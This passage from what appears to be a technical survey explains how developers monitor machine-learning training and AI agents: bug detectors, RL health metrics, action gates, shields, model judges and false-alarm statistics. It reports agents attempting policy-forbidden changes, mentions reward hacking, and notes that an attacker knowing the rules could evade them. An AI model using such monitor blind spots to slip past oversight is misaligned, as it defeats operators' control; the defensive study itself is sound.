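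To set a threshold, TTrace runs the reference twice, the second time with inputs altered by about one rounding error. The difference between the two runs shows how much rounding alone can change each tensor. In the examples Jiang, Fu and colleagues plotted, rounding produced errors about the size of one rounding step, and bugs produced errors about 100 times larger. To locate a bug, TTrace then gives each part of the model identical inputs in both programs, so an error in one part cannot spread to the next.

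TTrace detected 11 known silent bugs in the training library Megatron-LM and related software, plus three new ones, all of which NVIDIA confirmed. For one bug, the loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ from the reference by 3 per cent, while TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. TTrace needs a reference that fits on one GPU, usually a smaller version of the model, and checking a single step can't reveal a fault that develops later.

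Zhou and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by requiring every bit to match. Their tool, OpGuard, compares two runs that should do the same arithmetic, for example before and after a software update. It fixes the random seeds, data order and order of summation, then records a fingerprint of the data entering and leaving each major operation. The search for a fault starts at the first operation whose fingerprints differ. In the word-table case above, the fault was a race condition that had been in PyTorch for seven years. An early version of OpGuard pointed to the first operation that read the corrupted table, one step after the fault.

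ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard on 20 production failures, and each time it led them to either the faulty operation or the first operation to use its result. For 11 failures with reliable records, manual diagnosis had taken between 4 hours and 14 days, while engineers estimated 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard. The comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because the OpGuard estimates are rough and cover only inspecting and confirming its result, not running the training again.

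Zhou and colleagues also adapted TTrace to the same 20 failures, although only four had a natural single-GPU version. TTrace flagged 11 of the failures, missing very small corruptions that fell within its allowance for rounding. Exact matching finds these corruptions, but it also flags harmless differences such as unused padding. Engineers usually found two to ten harmless differences on each new model. They took two or three minutes to dismiss each one and added a filter so that it was not flagged again.

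OpGuard slows training more when it compares more operations. Checking nearly everything makes training take 1.8 to 1.95 times as long, and skipping trusted operations reduces that to 1.25 to 1.45 times. A lighter mode, which checks only data passing between machines, adds at most about 1 per cent to training time and can run throughout training. It identified 21 machines with silent data corruption that had passed their manufacturers' health checks.

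For software bugs, though, engineers usually use OpGuard after something else has raised an alarm. It also needs the fault to occur again. One failure on 1,024 machines did not recur in a replay on 512, because the replay left out the faulty machine. And if the reference has the same bug, the two runs match and OpGuard finds nothing.

### Policy entropy and reward spread

The checks so far apply to any neural network. A reinforcement learning agent also has a policy, the probabilities it gives to its possible actions, and a policy can go wrong even when every calculation is correct. Entropy measures how widely it spreads those probabilities. For a language model choosing its next token (a word or part of one), *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) gives the standard definition, which amounts to

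H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of token *a*. Developers average this over all the tokens in a batch of answers. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17.

When entropy nears zero, the agent gives almost the same answer every time, so it has little left to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls entropy the most predictive signal and treats a steady fall from about 0.4 to below 0.05 as a sign of impending collapse. It reports that most failed runs show some warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks.

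Some decline is normal, since an agent that learns which answers work should become more certain. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to such runs:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

R is performance, and *a* and *b* are constants for the run. Performance rises as entropy falls, but it can't exceed *b* − *a*, its value at zero entropy. A fall in entropy is therefore more worrying when test scores have stopped improving. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), the entropy of a model trained with GRPO, a common update rule, had mostly disappeared after about 175 steps, and its test score levelled off at around the same point. A model trained with a method that kept entropy stable continued to improve.

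The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives more direct evidence that preventing collapse helps. Its developers added a loss term that favours higher entropy and compared two strengths. The stronger one prevented collapse more effectively and led to better test results. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the link between entropy and performance depends heavily on the task, so entropy can't replace a test score. It also finds that models whose entropy collapsed were less well calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right.

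Thresholds also vary between models. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) proposes flagging a model before reinforcement learning starts if its entropy is below 0.18, then checking at step 150 whether it has lost half the entropy it had at step 10. The models in that study started with entropy between 0.120 and 0.249, well below the 0.4 in the practical guide. Both cut-offs come from Qwen models, and the paper generalizes only the finding that lower starting entropy predicts worse results. In its experiments, the usual practice of picking the starting model with the best first-attempt accuracy would have selected the one that did worst after reinforcement learning.

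*What Broke & Why* also recommends watching the spread of rewards. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and compares every reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

Answers with a positive Aᵢ become more likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With eight answers per question, each right half the time, fewer than 1 per cent of groups have identical rewards. That share rises to 66 per cent if each answer is right 95 per cent of the time. A small spread is normal when the agent has mastered its questions, in which case the average reward is also high. If the average is low, a small spread suggests that the questions are too hard or that the scoring function is broken.

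### Divergence from a reference policy

Developers often keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and measure how far the agent has moved from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π_ref(a))

The divergence between the agent's policy and the reference policy is zero when the two agree. If the reference gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the agent now gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37. A gradual rise is normal because the agent has to change as it learns. A sudden jump suggests that a single update changed the agent too much.

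*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why a monitor needs the whole history of the model's divergence from the reference. The researchers trained a model in successive rounds. In the fifth, one very large update at step 20 caused the divergence to peak at 0.742, about nine times the previous round's maximum. A penalty for diverging then pulled the model back towards the reference, but the model learned nothing useful. The divergence ended at 0.055, the lowest final value of all five rounds, and the entropy ended at 1.27, within the range of the earlier rounds, so a check on the final values alone would have missed the failure.

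Measured divergence also depends on which model is used as the reference. Each round measured divergence from the previous round's model, so a model could move far from the original in small steps without a large reading in any round.

For agents that use tools, *What Broke & Why* suggests tracking the share of outputs that the harness can't parse. A rise in this share is an early sign that the model is drifting from the format it learned, and it is easier to interpret than a divergence.

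### Agreement between sampler and trainer

The phantom clipping described earlier comes from a disagreement between sampler and trainer over a token's probability. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates that disagreement from real learning with two ratios:

mismatch ratio = p / q

update ratio = π / p

Here *q* is the sampler's probability for a token, *p* is the trainer's probability with the same weights, and π is the trainer's probability after the weights have changed. The mismatch ratio, *p*/*q*, should be 1, while the update ratio, π/*p*, should move away from 1 as the agent learns. A program that divides π by *q* directly gets the product of the two ratios, which doesn't show whether a change came from a numerical fault or from learning.

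The average disagreement can hide the tokens that matter. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that training often collapsed because of a few tokens, or even one, in an answer. The sampler gave such a token a probability above 0.4, while the trainer gave it about 0.01. The gap for the other tokens in the answer averaged around 0.001. In a 1,000-token answer, one gap of 0.39 would raise the average only from 0.001 to 0.0014. The developers therefore limited the gap per token and filtered out the data that exceeded the limit.

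*Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that this disagreement was often the earliest sign of collapse, ahead of entropy and gradient norm. That finding alone does not show that the disagreement causes the collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests for causation by using a system in which the two programs agree exactly as a baseline. In that comparison, small numerical disagreements alone were enough to make training collapse.

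A reading above zero is normal in most systems. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the part of the mismatch that comes from arithmetic stays roughly constant during training. Many systems also let the sampler use slightly older weights to save time, which adds a difference that is not a bug. Comparing the sampler and the trainer on the same version of the weights removes this difference. If the mismatch still rises, that is a better reason for an alarm than a small constant gap.

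### Value-function fit and probe environments

Many agents also learn a value function, a prediction of the total reward they will collect from a given situation. The update rule uses it to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. (GRPO uses the group's average instead, so this check does not apply to it.) A common measure of fit is explained variance:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

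G is the reward the agent went on to collect, V is the prediction, and Var is the variance. Suppose half of all attempts earn 0 and half earn 10, and the value function predicts 1 for the first group and 9 for the second. The rewards have a variance of 25 and the errors have a variance of 1, so the explained variance is 0.96. Predicting 5 every time would give 0, and a negative value means that the predictions do worse than a constant.

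A value near zero is normal early in training, and the fit can drop for a while when the agent discovers a new strategy. A value near zero also means little when nearly all attempts earn the same reward, because the formula divides by a number close to zero. If it stays near zero long after the rewards have begun to vary, the value function may not be receiving the right inputs or learning at all.

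The measure ignores constant errors. Predictions that are all exactly 100 too high give a perfect score of 1, so a monitor should track the average error as well. A good fit also doesn't mean that the reward is right. A value function could accurately predict how many points the boat in CoastRunners would earn by going in circles.

Probe environments test the learning program on tasks so small that the right answer is known in advance. Each one adds a single difficulty, so a failure narrows down the cause:

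- The agent has one action and always earns 1. Its value function should learn to predict 1. If it doesn't, the fault is probably in the value function's loss or optimiser.
- The agent sees either +1 or −1 and earns that amount. If the predictions stay near 0, the observation may not be reaching the value function.
- The agent takes two steps and earns 1 at the end. If the program discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, the first situation should have a value of 0.9. A different answer suggests an error in how the program passes rewards back through time.
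- The agent chooses between an action that earns 1 and one that earns −1. It should almost always choose the first. If it learns to prefer the second, the update may have the wrong sign.

These probe tasks are small enough to run after every code change, and a developer can set a clear threshold, such as a value within 0.05 of the right answer. A random seed may occasionally give a slow start, so it makes sense to repeat a failed probe before looking for a bug.

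Passing these tests shows only that the basic learning rule works on a small problem. The BLOOM bug occurred only when a model was split across several GPUs, and a rounding mismatch may matter only with a large vocabulary and long answers. The tests that Gwardys built for untrained models have a similar limit. Of 18 real silent errors in TrainCheck's public collection, only three were of a kind that such tests could detect.

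## Checks on the agent's actions

A training program can pass every probe and still produce an agent that refunds the wrong order. Once an agent can spend money, change records or move machinery, a monitor can also check its actions. A check before an action can block it, and a check afterwards can show whether it had the intended effect. The monitor can also check a whole sequence of actions, because actions that are acceptable individually can have an unacceptable combined effect.

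### One refund, checked three ways

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle returns. A customer paid 80 dollars by card for a 50-dollar kettle and a 30-dollar lamp, and has sent back the lamp. The model asks the harness to make this call:

refund(order = 1187, item = lamp, amount = 30, method = card)

Before making it, the harness reads the order from the shop's database and tests four conditions:

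- The order belongs to the customer who logged in.
- The warehouse has recorded the item as returned.
- 0 < amount ≤ paid − already refunded
- The refund goes to the payment method that the customer used.

All four conditions hold, so the call goes ahead. Engineers use the term "gate" for a check that can refuse an action before it happens. This gate doesn't depend on anything the model wrote about the order. If the customer had falsely claimed that the lamp was already at the warehouse, and the model had believed it, the second condition would still have failed.

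After the call, the harness reads the database again and tests the effect:

- refunded after = refunded before + amount
- paid − refunded = total price of the items the customer kept

The refunded total rose from 0 to 30 dollars, and 80 − 30 = 50 dollars, which is the price of the kettle. If the payment service had returned "success" without moving any money, both conditions would have failed, and the harness could have stopped the model from telling the customer that the refund was on its way.

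The opposite fault occurs when the service pays the refund but its reply never arrives. The model gets a timeout and tries again. The gate allows the second call because 30 dollars is less than the 50 dollars not yet refunded, and the customer receives 60 dollars for a 30-dollar lamp. The gate would block only a third attempt, because just 20 dollars would be left. Reading the database after the first call prevents the second refund by showing that the first went through.

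Conditions on a sequence need a record of earlier calls:

- Budget: the agent's refunds over the past 24 hours total at most 2,000 dollars.
- Repetition: no two refunds in a conversation have the same order, item and amount.
- Progress: out of any ten calls in a row, at least one changes the database or returns a record that the agent had not yet read.
- Open duties: after accepting a return, the agent can't close the conversation until it has made the refund or handed over to a person.

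The repetition check would also have caught the duplicate refund, but it would raise a false alarm for a customer who returned two identical lamps, unless each lamp had its own item number. Open duties are easy to forget because the failure is a missing action, which leaves no call for a gate to inspect. *MENTOR* (2026) treats them as a separate feature in its comparison of monitors for language-model agents, and gives full credit only to monitors that keep the agent from finishing while a duty is open.

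### Gates that raised task success

Many tools check only the form of a request. In the airline tasks of tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Advani used, the cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if this violates the airline's policy, a document the model is instructed to follow. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78 per cent of one agent's failures on these tasks left the database wrong without any tool returning an error.

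Reddy and colleagues placed four gates in front of the agent's tools. Each gate is a short function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and makes no model calls. If a gate refuses a tool call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. To audit the gates, they counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the change that the call would have made.

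| Gate | Condition for allowing the call | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken make the booking eligible | 161 | 161 |
| Read before writing | The agent has read the record in this session | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | The change follows the free-bag allowance and removes no bags against policy | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 |

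The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and attempted each of 50 tasks five times. The gates raised its successes from 74 to 105 out of 250 attempts (29.6 to 42.0 per cent). The share of tasks that the agent solved on all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 per cent. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain in successes, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent.

Refusing an agent's actions can help it finish its work. The benchmark grades the final database, so an agent that wrongly cancels a reservation has usually failed, whatever it does next. If a gate refuses the cancellation, the reservation stays in place and the agent can try again. The results fit this explanation. On the 26 tasks where a gate refused at least one call, success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In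 one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates solved it in all 16 runs, compared with at most one run in 16 for agents without them.

Part of the gain may come from the reasons given for refusals, since the agent can learn something about the policy from them. Reddy and colleagues did not test gates that refuse without explanation, nor did they try simply stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt. They also wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same set of tasks.

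The cancellation gate produced most of the improvement. When Reddy and colleagues removed gates one at a time from a larger set of five, only removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. The passenger-count gate was always right, but removing it did not lower the success rate, since an agent can fail a task even after a gate has stopped one mistake. In another task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. A repetition check could have ended those runs early or called a person.

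Newer models may need gates less often, but GPT-5.2 also attempted forbidden changes. Its success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent with gates, in a single set of runs. Gates did not help in tau2-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden calls. Successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a mistake in one gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

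If a gate crashes, Reddy and colleagues' harness logs the error and lets the call through. This keeps a broken gate from stopping legitimate work, but no one will notice the failure unless they read the log.

Someone also has to write the gates. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model translate written policies into rules and found that many were unusable. For example, the model turned a clause about authenticating the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two login tools. Their compiler checks each rule against the tool definitions without using a model. It repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the airline rules and 13 per cent of the retail rules for such defects.

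With the surviving rules in place, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent in the airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent in retail. The airline agent also made fewer state-changing calls, 116 instead of 353, so its violations fell from 234 to 3.

### Contracts on tool results

A permitted tool call can still return bad data, such as a negative price or an old error page in the expected format, and an agent may treat it as fact. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) checks tool results against "outcome contracts", which are conditions that a result should satisfy given the call that produced it.

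Like TrainCheck's invariants, many of these contracts come from records of fault-free runs. The program keeps a condition only if every example satisfies it and there are enough examples. It requires at least three examples for the condition that a price is positive, and two for the condition that a returned flight number matches the one requested. For a simulated shop, Panthi and Abdelfattah took the contracts from the order database. An order's status must be one of a known set, item prices must be positive, and the net payment must equal their total unless the customer cancelled the order. The payment condition closely resembles the second after-check in the refund example.

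When a result breaks a contract, the monitor passes it on unchanged with a note attached. The note identifies the broken condition and lists other tools the agent could use. The monitor blocks nothing, and the agent can ignore the note.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested this by corrupting what agents read while leaving the underlying records intact. They ran four models on 80 tasks from ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools fail partway through a job. Completions rose from 35 to 90 out of 320 (10.9 to 28.1 per cent). For a fifth model, from another company, completions rose from 5 to 20 out of 80.

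The gain seems to come from the list of alternative tools rather than the warning itself. In a separate experiment, agents completed 29 of 114 runs with no warnings, 30 with a general warning on every result, and 43 when that warning included the list.

In the shop tests, completions rose from 6 to 20 out of 50 when the monitor flagged a corrupted order status, but stayed at 35 out of 50 when it flagged payments that did not add up, with nine tasks gained and nine lost. Results were similar with a second model. Panthi and Abdelfattah point out that the monitor's notes helped most where the fault would otherwise have stopped the agent, and 70 per cent of the agents with bad payment data finished anyway. In a test on AppWorld tasks, most agents also finished despite the fault, and completions were 25 out of 32 with and without the notes.

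An agent can finish a task and still pass bad data along. In a further test, someone who had not seen the contracts designed faults based on real incidents. The bad value was traceable in 122 runs without notes. It reached a later call or the final answer in 27 of them, and 17 of those 27 passed the benchmark. Detecting a fault can therefore matter to an operator even when the fault doesn't change the agent's score.

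The monitor caught only about 46 per cent of those faults. It detected 83 per cent of the errors in structured values such as numbers and categories, but only 22 per cent of those in plausible text. It can also do harm when nothing is wrong. Agents completed 74 of 114 fault-free runs both with and without the monitor, but the totals were equal because five tasks gained with the monitor offset five lost.

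### AgentSpec, a language for rules

The checks described so far are separate pieces of code. AgentSpec, a small programming language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed for rules about agents, puts them into a common form. A rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, as in this example about sending money:

- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Condition: the recipient is not a verified family member.
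- Response: ask the user to confirm.

A rule's condition describes the violation, so the refund gate's limit would be written as "amount > paid − already refunded". A rule can run before an action, after its result arrives, or when the agent tries to finish. It can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a prepared action, or have the model reconsider.

Wang and colleagues first tried 25 rules on an agent that received 750 requests for risky code, 30 for each kind of risk. According to their published counts, the agent was about to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79 per cent. The rate was 91 per cent excluding two categories in which the programs did not contain the requested flaw. Reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

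Without the rules, an agent in a simulated household completed up to 79 per cent of the dangerous tasks in a category, such as those that broke objects. With the rules on, it completed none in any of ten categories. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. In eight driving scenarios that had previously led to illegal or failed manoeuvres, the rules prevented these every time.

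Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results show how well the rules work on anticipated dangers. Rules written by a language model prevented the problem in five of the eight driving scenarios. Given a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, the model wrote a rule that banned all pouring, which would also stop a robot from watering a plant.

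### How a shield is built

A test of the current state can come too late for a physical system. A car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge, when nothing has gone wrong yet. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) addressed this by computing in advance which actions could lead to an unavoidable violation. They called the resulting program a shield and adapted the idea from earlier work on controllers that don't learn.

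One of their examples is an agent that opens and closes the valve of a hot-water tank. They build its shield in four steps:

1. Write down the requirement. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.
2. Make a simple model of the environment. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out.
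3. Find the safe states by treating the problem as a game in which the environment chooses the worst flows that the model allows. Mark every state that breaks the requirement as unsafe, then every state from which no choice of valve setting can be sure of avoiding an unsafe one. Repeat until there is nothing left to mark.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that lead to another safe state for every flow in the model.

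Suppose the tank contains 93 litres. If the agent opens the valve, up to 6 litres could enter over the next three seconds with none leaving, raising the level to 99. From 94 litres, the level could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. Closing the valve at 3 litres could empty the tank before the agent is allowed to reopen it, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

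A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice with a safe one. This second method also works on an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, a robot in a grid, a simulated car and a submarine video game. The shielded agents met their requirements and performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the experiment. The times they reported for computing a shield were about two seconds or less.

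The guarantee holds only if the model covers what really happens. If a faulty pump delivered 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102. A monitor should therefore check the model as well, and raise an alarm as soon as the inflow exceeds 2 litres a second, even if the tank is half empty.

Some newer shields work with probabilities instead of the worst case. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that calculates the risk of every action in every state and removes those that are too risky. In a grid world where agents can slip into lava, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training with few violations. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but broke the safety requirement throughout training.

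*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a robot whose actions are overridden by a safety shield may get stuck in a safe position and never complete its task. A progress check would detect this failure, but safety conditions would not, because the robot remains safe.

### Explicit conditions and model judges

Every check in this section can test only what someone could specify and the monitor can observe. The shop might promise a refund for a lamp that looks clearly different from its picture, but no field in the order database records whether it does. If a warehouse worker scans the wrong parcel, the refund gate will approve a refund for a lamp that never came back. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which expresses its security policies as logical rules, warns that a missing exception can still lead to a wrong decision.

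A language model can judge an action without an exact condition, so it can consider cases nobody wrote a rule for. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared model judges with a set of 174 text-pattern rules on 560 actions that a monitor should have blocked. The rules missed 13.4 per cent, and one of the model judges missed 10.5 per cent. The rules' developers had tuned them on some of these actions and added rules after seeing misses on others. The rules missed 52.9 per cent of a subset from a field they were not designed for, which included cloud credentials and databases.

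Rules and judges also tend to miss different actions. The rules and the judge both missed an action in 1.3 per cent of cases, close to what Yang would expect if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent would both have missed the same action in 1.1 per cent of cases if their errors were independent, but they did so in 5.2 per cent. Adding rules to one judge would therefore have been better than adding a second judge. However, nobody was trying to evade the monitor in these tests, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

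*AgentTrust* (2026) reports a similar gain. With an added judge that could overrule the rules only when it was confident, misses fell from 6.1 to 0.9 per cent and false alarms stayed at 2.1 per cent. The 630 actions in that test make up more than half of Yang's collection, so the two studies do not independently confirm the gain.

Rules are more consistent than judges, since a rule always gives the same answer to the same input until someone edits it. A judge can change without its operator doing anything. During Yang's experiment, the provider ran a version of one judge other than the one requested in 50 of 112 batches. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was the model version recorded with each call.

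Rules also run faster. Wang and colleagues measured about 3 milliseconds to evaluate AgentSpec's conditions in coding tasks that took 25 seconds on average. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), AgentSpec added practically no time to a simulated robot's task. Monitors that called a specially trained model once per check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task, and those that made several model calls added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

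Yu and colleagues found that having a judge review every state-changing call made customer-service conversations take 74 per cent longer on average. Panthi and Abdelfattah's notes added 7 per cent to the cost of running the agents, while a second model that reviewed calls in advance added 498 per cent. These figures exclude the work of writing and maintaining rules, some of which is avoided by using a judge.

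*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends using both rules and judges, and never letting a judge's approval override a rule's refusal. This keeps a persuasive but mistaken judge from letting a forbidden action through, but it also means a judge could not have corrected any of the baggage gate's 40 wrong refusals.

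## How many checks to run: false alarms, coverage and overhead

Each rule, judge or invariant added to a monitor usually catches some additional failures, but it also brings its own false alarms, and these add up quickly.

Let *a* be the probability that one check fires on a day when nothing is wrong. The check then stays silent with probability 1 − *a*. If *m* checks err independently of one another, all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *a*)^*m*, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

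1 − (1 − a)^m

A check that fires falsely on 0.1 per cent of days does so about once in three years. A monitor with 100 such checks raises a false alarm on 9.5 per cent of days. When the rates are this small, multiplying the number of checks, *m*, by the daily false-alarm rate of each, *a*, gives nearly the same figure, 10 per cent. Over 30 days the checks have 3,000 chances to fire falsely, and the probability of at least one false alarm is 95 per cent.

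By the same formula, if 100 checks are to raise false alarms on only one day in 100, each may fire falsely on only 0.01 per cent of days, or once in 27 years. A rate that low takes a long time to confirm. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a false alarm show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below even 0.1 per cent a day would therefore take about 3,000 days without a false alarm. Operators can gather this evidence faster by replaying a check against the logs of old runs, provided those runs were correct and resemble the new ones.

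*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes SilentGuard, a harness that checks the results language-model agents get from online databases. SilentGuard estimates each learned check's false-alarm rate as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of fault-free examples on which the check held. A check that held on three examples has an estimated rate of 20 per cent, and it takes 98 examples to reach 1 per cent. When a check fails, SilentGuard withholds the result only if that check's estimated rate is 1 per cent or lower, and otherwise attaches a warning.

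Some of SilentGuard's checks get an estimate of zero because they must hold for any database that filters correctly. For example, the number of samples from women plus the number not from women must equal the total number of samples. SilentGuard itself sends the extra queries these checks need. The estimate of zero is valid only if nobody adds a sample between queries.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports no false positives in 64 cases for its checks on agents. The estimated rate would be 1.5 per cent under the formula that Dip and colleagues use. A true rate as high as 4.6 per cent would still produce no false positives in 64 cases one time in 20.

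### Alarm precision when failures are rare

Suppose a real fault occurs on 1 per cent of days and the monitor with 100 checks catches it 90 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 days, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 faults and raises 943 false alarms on the other 9,900 days. Only 90 of the 1,033 alarms are real, so the alarm precision is about 9 per cent.

The same monitor would have much higher precision, 90 per cent, in a test where half the days had a fault. Precision measured on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in use. In one experiment by Dip and colleagues, a language model that judged tool results flagged 82.4 per cent of the runs with a fault and 13.9 per cent of those without. At those rates, 86 per cent of its flags would be right if half of all runs were faulty, but fewer than 6 per cent would be right if only 1 per cent of runs were faulty.

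One remedy is to make every threshold stricter. Reaching 90 per cent precision this way would require cutting the false alarms from 943 to 10, or about one per check every 100,000 days. Thresholds that strict would miss many real faults.

A confirmation step usually has smaller drawbacks. The monitor runs a second, more careful test only after an alarm. If that test rejects 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 95 per cent of the real ones, about 9 false alarms and 86 real ones remain, raising precision to about 90 per cent. However, the monitor now catches 85.5 per cent of faults instead of 90. The second test runs on only about one day in ten, so each run can have ten times the overhead of a daily test for the same total.

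The confirmation has to use different evidence from the first check, because running the same code on the same bad reading would repeat the false alarm. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real alarm because the fault doesn't recur. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports running an identical small training job 50 times on one defective GPU. The loss went wrong in only one run. An engineer who repeated the job once after an alarm would almost certainly have seen a normal result and cleared the machine.

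According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google checked alarms during training by immediately repeating any step with suspicious measurements and comparing checksums from each chip to find the faulty one. It repeated about 0.25 per cent of steps, and 6 per cent of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. In 10,000 steps, that is about 25 repeats and one or two real faults.

Google could use a sensitive first check with a precision of only 6 per cent because a false alarm meant repeating roughly one step. That precision would be unacceptable if an engineer had to respond to every alarm. The time needed to find a machine with silent data corruption on a large run fell from many hours to a few minutes. However, corruption too slight to trigger the first check would never have reached the second.

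### Voting and correlated checks

A monitor can also run several checks at once and combine their results. If it runs three independent checks, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and a detection rate of 90 per cent, and any one of them can raise the alarm, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 per cent, and the combined detection rate is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9 per cent.

If two of the three have to agree, the false-alarm rate is

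3a²(1 − a) + a³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two checks can fire, and the second covers all three firing. With *a* at 1 per cent, the combined false alarm rate is 0.03 per cent. For a detection rate of 90 per cent, the same formula gives a combined detection rate of 97.2 per cent. Two-of-three voting therefore produces about a thirtieth of the false alarms of a single check and fewer than a third of the misses.

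These figures hold only if the checks err independently. Checks that read the same signal, share code or rely on similar models tend to go wrong together. If all three checks give the same answer in some fraction of cases and err independently in the rest, that fraction is the correlation between any two of them. Each check still has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and a detection rate of 90 per cent.

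| Correlation | Any of three: false alarms | Any of three: detection | Two of three: false alarms | Two of three: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.97% | 99.9% | 0.03% | 97.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.77% | 98.9% | 0.13% | 96.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.99% | 95.0% | 0.51% | 93.6% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 90.0% | 1.00% | 90.0% |

Under two-of-three voting, a correlation of only 0.1 between checks makes false alarms more than four times as frequent as with independent checks. At 0.5 they are 17 times as frequent. At a correlation of 1, running three checks is no better than running one.

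Correlations of this size do occur. In Yang's comparison, the two model judges' misses had a correlation of about 0.44, while the misses of the text-pattern rules and the judge were almost uncorrelated. Three checks that use different signals are therefore likely to be more useful than three versions of the best check.

Correlation also changes the earlier result for 100 checks. If they form ten groups of ten and the checks in each group always fire together, false alarms occur on 1 per cent of days instead of 9.5 per cent, but the monitor detects no more than ten checks would. Whatever the correlation, the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed *m* times *a*, so an operator who doesn't know how the checks are related can safely use that product as a false-alarm budget.

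Voting can work across computers as well as across checks. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SDCHunter, a system that ByteDance uses to find defective GPUs after a training run has behaved strangely. It splits the cluster into two halves and has both process the same data. If their results differ, there is no majority, so it adds a third copy on spare machines and compares all three. The vote fails if every copy is corrupted in the same way, and engineers then have to test against machines they know to be good. Zheng and colleagues consider such identical corruption unlikely because hardware defects are rare and independent.

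### Repeated looks at the same run

The false-alarm formula applies to repeated runs of one check as well as to separate checks. If a check runs every hour on fresh data and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run, it raises at least one false alarm on 2.4 per cent of days.

Many monitors test all the data they have collected so far, such as an agent's average score since Monday. Successive looks then share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than it would if each look used new data, but it still grows. For normally distributed scores and a threshold that gives a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at a single look, the chance rises to 14 per cent after five looks, 19 per cent after ten and 37 per cent after 100. The average varies a little even when nothing is wrong, and crossing the threshold once sets off the alarm, even if the average would later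 have come back.

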